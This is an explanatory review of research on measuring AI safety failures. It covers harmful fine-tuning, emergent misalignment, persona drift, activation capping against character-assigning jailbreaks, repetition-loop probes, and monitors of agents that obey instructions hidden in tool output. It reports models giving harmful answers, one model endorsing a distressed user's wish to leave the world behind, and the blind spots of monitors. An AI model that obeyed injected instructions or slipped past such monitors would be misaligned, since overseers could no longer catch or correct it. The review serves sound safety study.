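If the refusal rate were a sufficient state variable, two models with the same rate would respond alike to the same further training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. One copy of each model received safety training. Another was trained on harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Both copies ended with attack success rates near zero on a standard set of 320 harmful requests.

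When both copies were then trained on the same new harmful examples, the copy with earlier harmful training became unsafe faster at all three sizes. That earlier training had a lasting effect that the refusal rate did not reflect, much as an overload leaves compressed metal around a crack tip that K does not account for.

Yang, Yan and colleagues looked for the difference inside the models before the new training began. While a model writes a refusal, their probe converts the activations of a middle layer into the 20 words that the layer most favors. A second language model, which doesn't know which copy it is judging, counts the words that name a harmful goal or a means to it. The copy with the harmful past had more such words on average at every size, but the largest gap was only 0.106 words out of 20. The probe therefore detects a difference in history, but its value has no known threshold,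 and a gap that small may be hard to measure reliably in a single model without its twin. It is not known whether VISAGE would separate the two copies, and trying this would be a fair test of VISAGE.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning, though it shifts to less influential regions of the weights. They measured the loss of six models on individual harmful texts before and after training on ordinary data. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.77 to 0.995, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary text. However, a uniform change in the losses doesn't affect the correlation, so it can stay high even when the safeguards fail. If losses of 8, 9 and 10 became 4, 5 and 6, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model had become far more likely to produce the harmful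 text.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can cause many kinds of bad behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model score from 0 to 100 how well the answers matched human values. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 before fine-tuning, 93.6 after training on secure code and 41.9 after training on insecure code. GPT-4o fell from 93.2 to 67.7.

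Physicists would describe a change like this with an order parameter, such as the density of water, which jumps at the boiling point and shows whether the water is liquid or steam. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that finding order parameters takes intuition and prior knowledge of the system, and proposes instead to detect transitions by measuring how much the whole distribution of a model's outputs changes.

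In August 2025 Arnold and Lörch applied order parameters to emergent misalignment. They described the parameters in plain English, had a language model score the outputs on them, and asked what share of the total change in outputs each parameter captured.

An invented example shows how such a share works. Before fine-tuning, half of a model's answers are safe and short, and half are safe and long. Afterward, 60 percent are safe and short, 10 percent are safe and long, and 30 percent are harmful and short. A common measure of the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (10 + 40 + 30)/2 = 40 points. The proportion of harmful answers rose by 30 points, so harmfulness alone captures three quarters of the change. The proportion of short answers rose by 40 points, so length alone captures all of it. The shares add up to more than 100 percent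 because the traits overlap, and length has the largest share even though harmfulness is the trait that matters for safety.

### A recovery that depended on length

Answer length also complicated the results of a real experiment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on sound financial advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered after only 40 examples in the second, and stayed aligned in the third. On its face, this suggested that misalignment is easy to cure and that the cure lasts.

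However, the sound advice was much longer than the risky advice. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the sound answers to match the risky ones in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with data on bad medical advice.

They also checked two internal signals that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. Both come from an adapter, a small set of extra weights that are the only weights fine-tuning changes. One signal is the size of the gradient, which had spiked in the earlier work. The other measures how sharply the adapter's path turns. It is the cosine of the angle between the direction back to the adapter's position five steps earlier and the direction on to its position five steps later. The cosine is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angle turn and +1 for a complete reversal.

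The path turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not change then. In later phases the signal rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming better or worse. Rao and colleagues conclude only that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is unreal. Their evidence comes from one model.

The best evidence for an internal signal comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identifies a "toxic persona" feature that distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones. Strengthening the feature increases misalignment, and suppressing it reduces misalignment. The feature sometimes gave earlier warning than sampled answers that a training procedure would cause misalignment. Persona directions are closely related. Neither the gradient nor the adapter's path has comparable causal support,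 so Rao's negative result doesn't carry over to this feature.

### Questionnaires and self-reports

Costa and Vicente think that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had each model play 100 characters and, as each one, answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality, rating each item from 0 to 5 ten times. Susceptibility is how much the average answer differs between characters. Robustness is the inverse of how much repeated answers to the same question by the same character vary, so a 75 percent fall in robustness means the answers vary about four times as much.

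Training on insecure code raised the models' susceptibility by 70 percent on average and lowered their robustness by 75 percent. GPT-4o gave the extreme answers 0 or 5 in 73 percent of cases, up from 19 percent. General knowledge scores did not fall detectably, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 questions correctly on a simple lookup task, so the models had not just become worse at everything.

But training on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60 percent, and raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48 percent. Most of the fall in robustness therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. The abstract of *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML gives a 65 percent fall and describes the effects as specific to the fine-tuning that causes misalignment. The fuller results support that claim better for susceptibility than for robustness.

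Susceptibility did track the loss of alignment when Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with sound medical advice as a control. The more a model's alignment score fell, the more its susceptibility rose, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96, though each correlation is based on four points. Susceptibility rose by only 4 to 16 percent, compared with 37 to 112 percent for insecure code. A 30 percent limit on the increase would flag every model trained on insecure code but none of the six trained on harmful advice.

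Developers could also ask a model whether it is misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it matched a description of a clearly aligned AI or a clearly misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96 percent of trials, while those trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice never chose it.

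Yet on the harmfulness test, the legal and security versions gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 92 and 97 percent of the questions, compared with 87 to 93 percent for the versions that described themselves as misaligned. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular inside each model. Measuring emergent misalignment may therefore require at least two numbers, and a monitor that relied on self-reports would miss some of the most harmful models.

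### Real transitions and artifacts of measurement

A cutoff in the scoring can make a steady change in a model look like a sudden transition. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if the judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Suppose every answer is coherent, and the alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As the average alignment score falls from 60 to 40, the share of misaligned answers rises from about 0.1 to 16 percent. As the average falls another 20 points, the share rises to 84 percent.

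The sharp edge of the safety basin also depends on how answers are scored. Chen and colleagues found it mainly when they scored each answer as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. When they used the probabilities the model gave to the text, the landscape was smooth. They argue that the basin is more than a product of the scoring cutoff, because inside it the sentences often change while the final answer stays correct. The edge also becomes sharper in larger models, as a physical transition does in larger systems. However, Peng and colleagues saw no such basin when they tested Llama 2's knowledge of mathematics, history and policy.

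A damage parameter needs to change smoothly up to a sudden failure, and the failure must always come at about the same value. K, for example, rises smoothly as a crack grows, and the plate still breaks all at once. If the point where a model suddenly fails moves when researchers change the judge or its cutoff, it is an artifact of the measurement. It is more likely to be a property of the model if it stays in place, recurs in new training runs, and remains after the data are matched for length and style.

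By that standard, the edge of the safety basin has some support because it appeared with two ways of judging answers and two sets of harmful requests. The sudden transition in emergent misalignment has less support because Rao and colleagues did not find the internal signals reliable, and the speed of recovery depended on answer length. The broad drop in alignment scores is better established because Costa and Vicente found it in four models with a matched control.

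None of the measures of emergent misalignment has a critical value or a law that predicts how it will change over the next thousand training examples. The toxic persona feature comes closest to forecasting misalignment, but it needs to be tested on new runs with an alarm level fixed in advance, as does the drift that precedes collapse in training runs.

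## Signals read from a running model: persona drift and repetition loops

The safety basin concerns a model's weights, which stay fixed while people use it. But the same model can give a sensible answer in one conversation and a dangerous one in the next, so predicting this kind of failure requires a number computed from the activations.

### Directions, projections and probes

Researchers usually find a direction by recording a model's activations during two contrasting behaviors, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that they average (5, 3) when a model answers as itself and (2, −1) when it plays a character. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first average projects to 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 and the second to 0.4. A response that projects to 3.2 is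 a little more than halfway from the character average to the ordinary one.

A projection ignores everything perpendicular to the direction. Activations of (4, 1) and (0, 4) both project to 3.2, although they are far apart. The ignored part matters only if it affects the behavior of interest.

Like a projection, a linear probe multiplies the activations by a fixed list of numbers and adds the products, but training chooses the numbers to separate labeled examples as well as possible. Both take very little extra compute, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

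Subtracting any two average activations gives a direction, even if the model doesn't use it. To check whether it does, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes, and see whether its behavior changes.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to answer as one helpful character, usually called the Assistant, but the network can play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction along which to measure how far a model has moved away from the Assistant. They studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights: Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3.

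Lu and colleagues started from 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each with another model's help. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model fully played its role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over these answers for each role, then averaged the results across roles and subtracted this from the average for ordinary answers. The difference is the Assistant Axis, and a high projection onto it means that the model's activations resemble those from its ordinary answers.

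Lu and colleagues found a similar direction without using the ordinary answers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to the roles alone. Consultants and reviewers were at one end of this direction, and bards and ghosts were at the other. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71.

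Steering the models along the axis changed their behavior. Qwen normally identifies itself as a language model even when a prompt tells it to be a software debugger. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. Pushing toward the Assistant made all three models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character.

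### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations the projection fell only slightly. It fell much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

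Users caused drift when they pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked it to describe its experiences or write in a distinctive literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, and the projection fell over many turns until the model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

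Coding may be less safe than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations on long, multi-step programming sessions. Some models drifted substantially, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. A few drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. This benchmark scored the models' replies instead of their activations, and its sessions were far longer than 15 turns, so the two results don't directly conflict.

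A model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where it was before, so drift mostly does not seem to build up over a conversation the way wear does. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a reply's projection, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much the projection changed from one reply to the next. However, the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far.

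In this respect the projection behaves like a load. Taking a weight off a plate removes the stress but leaves any crack in place. A law for how the projection changes would mainly have to predict what users will write.

### From drift to harm

To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of 10 unrelated questions, and they recorded the projection of its answer. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as a question about how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful requests after each of the 2,750 openings and calculated the share of harmful replies.

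The share of harmful replies tended to be larger the farther the first answer was from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations gives the fraction of the variation that a straight-line relationship explains, 15 to 27 percent. Using the projection to predict the share of harmful replies makes the typical error only 8 to 15 percent smaller than guessing the average every time.

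Some of the unexplained part may be chance, but probably not much. If the true rate is 10 percent, a measurement over 440 requests is typically off by about 1.4 points. The character the model plays matters more. Lu and colleagues note that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives harmful replies more often. In the two-entry example, they would be like (4, 1) and (0, 4), which differ but have the same projection, so the projection fails the test of sufficiency.

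The projection is more informative at the high end of the scale, where harmful replies were very rare. A high projection is good evidence that the model will not help with a harmful request, while a low one only means that it might. Similarly, reactor vessel steel far above its reference temperature is unlikely to break in a brittle way whatever cracks it contains, but whether cold steel breaks depends on the cracks. The Assistant Axis marks a fairly safe region but does not measure how close the model is to failure outside it.

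A model can still give harmful answers when its projection is in the safe region. In another test, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the model gave unethical answers. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to its normal range. The researchers then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused only half the time. The jailbreak was still in the conversation, and it continued to affect Qwen's answers after the projection had recovered.

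### Holding the projection above a floor

If a low projection is risky, one remedy is to prevent it. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although for this axis it sets a minimum. If h is the list of activations, v the direction and τ the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(projection of h − τ, 0)

With a minimum of 4, the rule changes activations of (4, 1), which project to 3.2, to (4.48, 1.64), which project to 4. It leaves activations that project above 4 as they are. It adds 0.8 times the direction to both (4, 1) and (0, 4), so the gap between them doesn't change.

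The researchers had to apply the rule at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 jailbreaks that assign a character, it cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its own summary. Without the rule, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so a 60 percent cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 percent. Lu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best layers and minimum using the same jailbreaks, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new ones.

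They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of their calibration data, which is about where the average Assistant reply falls. Capping therefore probably changes many ordinary replies slightly, as well as the unusual ones. The measured side effects are small, so this may not matter much in English.

The assistant persona axis differs more between languages than between repeated runs in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis for Qwen 3 in 31 languages. Two English runs gave axes with a cosine of 0.969. Between English and the other languages, the cosine ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two Swahili runs gave axes with a cosine of 0.886, so noise explains only a little of the gap. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English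 one, though Chinese was an exception.

English was also the only language in which Qwen's ordinary state was above the English minimum. In the other 30, capping would shift even ordinary replies, most strongly in the languages with the least text. Both the limit and the axis have to be measured separately for each language. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English one. The difference is small, and the comparison relies on machine translations that no person checked.

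### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used subtraction to find directions for single traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to hallucinate. They used these directions, which they called persona vectors, to steer models and to detect changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. The shift along a persona vector would therefore be a candidate for a damage parameter.

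Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned the models on several datasets, some of which cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. Every ten steps they saved a checkpoint and measured how far it had shifted along trait directions extracted before fine-tuning. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

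A single persona vector for "evil" missed only 3.7 percent of the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged 25.5 percent of the safe ones. A monitor that combined seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, missed 1.8 percent and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent. The seven traits mostly shifted together, and one combination of them explained 78.6 percent of the variation between runs. But that combination alone was not enough to predict misalignment, since two Llama runs that had shifted by almost the same amount along it gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent and 29.2 percent of the time.

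One reason is that fine-tuning shifts activations whatever it teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured the shift in 24 copies of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. A drift common to all 24 made up about half the size of each shift. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for traits with opposite behavior, such as caring for people and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. A large shift may therefore mean only that someone has fine-tuned the model.

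The monitor rarely gave advance notice. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the model crossed the 6 percent line in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. Nghiem and colleagues sensibly recommend using it to decide when to run a full behavioral test, since it takes little compute.

The alarm level also transferred poorly. Without refitting, their best monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model. After they refitted it on data from that model, it missed 16.4 percent. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting didn't fix that.

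### Repetition loops

People have to decide how much persona drift is too much. A repetition loop is easier to locate because it starts at a definite token. The model begins to repeat a phrase, a step of reasoning or a string of digits, and continues until it reaches the maximum response length.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models they tested looped on 5 to 62 percent of them. Before some loops, a model gets stuck and repeatedly tries to correct itself, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait." At first it repeats the same content in different words, and then the wording starts to repeat too. The activations for the same word in successive cycles become almost identical.

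Loops are also hard to leave. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) trained a model on a simple artificial task in which only one example in a thousand contained a loop. These examples hardly affected the start of a response, but once the model had looped for a while, the probability of another cycle rose toward 1. Like a running crack, a loop keeps itself going, so a useful measurement has to come before the loop starts.

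Duan and colleagues trained classifiers that distinguish looping from normal activations with more than 99 percent accuracy. That result doesn't show whether a loop can be predicted before it starts, because text in the middle of a loop is easy to recognize.

### Alarms before and after the onset

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) centered their evaluation on the onset, the first token of the first loop. They generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts with three models, Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which have 7 or 8 billion weights. Another model marked where each loop began, and people checked every response in the test set that had reached the maximum length.

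Their probes read the activations at one layer and give each token a score between 0 and 1. They trained the probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before the onset. They set the alarm threshold so that at most 5 percent of healthy responses in a separate validation set would trigger an alarm, and kept that threshold for the test.

The detection rate is the share of looping responses that set off an alarm at any point. The early-warning rate is the share of those alarms that came before the onset. The table gives the results for probes that read the models' own activations and compares them with alarms placed at random.

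| Model | Looping responses | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Early-warning rate, random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama 3.1 | 284 | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral | 315 | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

The three probes have nearly the same detection rate, but the one for Mistral usually raised its first alarm when the model was already looping. De Negri and colleagues also trained probes together with small adjustments to a copy of the model's lower layers, which requires running those layers a second time. The best of these still had an early-warning rate of only 39 percent on Mistral. The researchers suggest that in Mistral the signal of a coming loop may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

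AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier, does not show this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the probes scored above 0.99, but so did a rule that uses no activations and flags only the last token of any response that reaches the maximum length. This rule had the highest AUROC on Llama and Mistral, although its alarm always comes too late.

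Simple rules that measured repetition in the recent text, or the model's confidence in its next token, hardly ever gave earlier warning than random alarms. Text doesn't look repetitive until the first cycle is complete. The probes must have picked up something else on Apertus and Llama, but it wasn't strictly hidden information. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so the text and the weights together determine everything the activations contain, and a probe makes that information usable with little compute.

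The early warnings also transferred less well than the detections. On prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the probes for Llama and Mistral still detected almost every loop, but their early-warning rates fell to 20 and 12 percent.

### What an alarm is worth

The usefulness of a limit on a probe's score also depends on how often failures occur. The Apertus probe gave false alarms on 5.6 percent of the roughly 3,500 healthy responses in the test, or about 200, and gave early warning of 76 loops. A developer who stopped every response at the first alarm would therefore interrupt two or three healthy responses for each loop prevented. That may be acceptable if the program can generate the response again.

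False alarms are less acceptable when each one calls in a person, or when the monitor checks the same task many times. If each check of a safe task has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, ten checks have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one.

Gao studied a monitor for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Gao hid malicious instructions in a tool's output, and the monitor used the agent's activations just afterward to predict whether it would obey. The agent attempted each case ten times. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but when the alarm level was set to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. A level meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 19 percent. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed and considers the evidence too thin for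 a firm conclusion. In two of Gao's other tests, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64 and 72 percent of the failures at the 5 percent setting.

Gao also calculates that a limit must be based on at least 59 independent safe cases to give 95 percent confidence that it will produce false alarms in no more than 5 percent of new cases. The new cases must also resemble the safe ones. The agents in one of Gao's tests supplied only 23 safe cases, so the procedure did not set a limit.

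### Whether the signals measure closeness

An alarm at the onset of failure detects the failure, much as a microphone can pick up the sound of a plate breaking, but it doesn't measure how close the model was to failing beforehand. It can still be useful, since stopping a loop after 100 tokens is better than letting it run for 3,000.

A measure of closeness to failure has to change before the failure, and the probes for Apertus and Llama partly do this. They flagged tokens about three times as often in the last 256 positions before a loop began as earlier in the same responses. But they flagged only 19 percent of those positions on Apertus and 9 percent on Llama, so a single reading gives little information. The adjusted probes flagged more than half of those positions on Apertus, but also about 40 percent of the tokens long before the loop. Some of these flags may reflect how long the response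 already was, because most healthy responses end before loops typically begin. On Mistral, the probes flagged tokens no more often near the start of a loop than earlier.

Each value of the measure should also correspond to a definite chance of failure. Researchers could test this for loops by stopping a model at many points where the probe gives a score of, say, 0.3, generating the rest of each response 100 times, and counting how often it loops. If the share of responses that loop were about the same at every point, whatever the prompt, the score would measure closeness for that model. If the share were 2 percent after some prompts and 60 percent after others, the score would leave out something that affects the risk, however high its AUROC.

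The equivalent for the Assistant Axis would be to measure how strong a push away from the Assistant is needed before the model helps with a harmful request. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller push is enough in languages with little text, because the model's ordinary state is already closer to the role-playing end. If the projection measured closeness to failure, two conversations with the same projection would need the same push. But a conversation in which the model plays an angel and one in which it plays a demon would probably need different pushes, even if their projections were the same.

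## Task length as load: METR's time horizon

Projections and probes require access to a network's activations, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, only needs to be able to run the model. Its researchers give the model tasks, record which ones it completes, and compare the results with how long the same tasks take skilled people. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. Task length acts as the load and the time horizon as the resistance, both measured in minutes.

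### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take people a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster.

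People with an average of about five years' relevant experience made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

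success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 0.8.

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (2025), doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter and doubled at nearly the same pace.

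### One model's curve

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve of success probability against task length. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and even at 289 minutes. Task length doubles 3.42 times between them, so each doubling lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by about 0.41, which cuts the odds by about a third.

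An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the curve gives a success rate of about 43 percent. A five-minute task is 5.85 doublings shorter, which gives about 91 percent. These estimates are reasonable for a model that METR tested on tasks of roughly those lengths.

The same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of about an eighth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to read the question. These figures are not reliable estimates for Opus 4.5, because they come from a curve fitted mainly to much longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found a jump in success rates between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, so a single smooth curve does not fit well there.

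*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new measurements, explains why it reports no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If the scoring programs for two tasks in a hundred reject correct answers, no model can reach 99 percent. The safety criterion for reactor vessels is a failure frequency of one in a million per year, while METR measures horizons at failure rates of one in two and one in five.

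### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve with a physical interpretation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. The success rate is then

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

which has the form of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares its success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to get through a two-day task.

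Under this model the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured value was 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.5 the prediction is 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter:

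success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the agent progresses if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
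| Logistic, through both measured horizons | 7 seconds | 27 minutes | 43% |
| Constant failure rate | 4 minutes | 93 minutes | 32% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 15 seconds | 44 minutes | 39% |

The three curves are similar at eight hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost 40. A Weibull curve through both of Opus 4.5's measured horizons would need a k of about 0.48, between the AI and human values. Yet Hamilton's fit to the full data gave the model a k typical of AI models, which puzzled Ord. Hamilton also found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, although their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that horizons at that level of reliability are very uncertain.

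A declining failure rate may also come from the mix of tasks. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance for each hour of a hard one. It completes 50 percent of the one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict 25 percent for the two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 41 percent, nearly all of them easy. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. If he is right, the shape of the curve depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent.

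### Equal length, unequal difficulty

A serious problem with using task length as a load is that tasks of similar length can differ widely in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeds every time on about a third and fails every time on another third. Its results vary only on the remaining third. If a third of the steel plates at a given K always broke and a third never did, engineers would conclude that K left out something that affects fracture.

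People who design school and university tests have a standard way to deal with questions of unequal difficulty, called item response theory. It gives each test-taker one ability a and each question one difficulty d, and sets

success rate = 1/(1 + e^(d − a))

A model with an ability of 2 answers a question of difficulty 1 correctly 73 percent of the time and a question of difficulty 4 only 12 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, much as an engineer compares a load with a resistance. But statisticians infer both ability and difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the scale has no natural unit or zero. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged.

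Kwa and colleagues borrowed the logistic form of this theory and replaced the inferred difficulties with the logarithm of human time. This substitution gives the horizon a unit people understand, but it assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with that logarithm. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the relation between difficulty and log time take any smooth shape. Difficulty rose nearly in a straight line at most lengths, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

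Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the upper end of this flat stretch. If five-minute tasks are about as hard for models as half-hour ones, its success rate on them would be close to 80%, rather than 91%. A change of one or two percentage points in its success rate could also move the 80% horizon by many minutes. Fithian's revised horizons predicted held-out results better than the originals did.

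### From the test suite to the workplace

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them. To see whether messiness affected performance, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

A task's measured length depends on who is timed doing it. METR had contractors work on a small set of real changes to its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models' success rates matched the predictions from the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times implied. METR recommends reading a two-hour horizon as what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours.

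Other kinds of work give different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with less detailed data. The trends were similarly exponential, and METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

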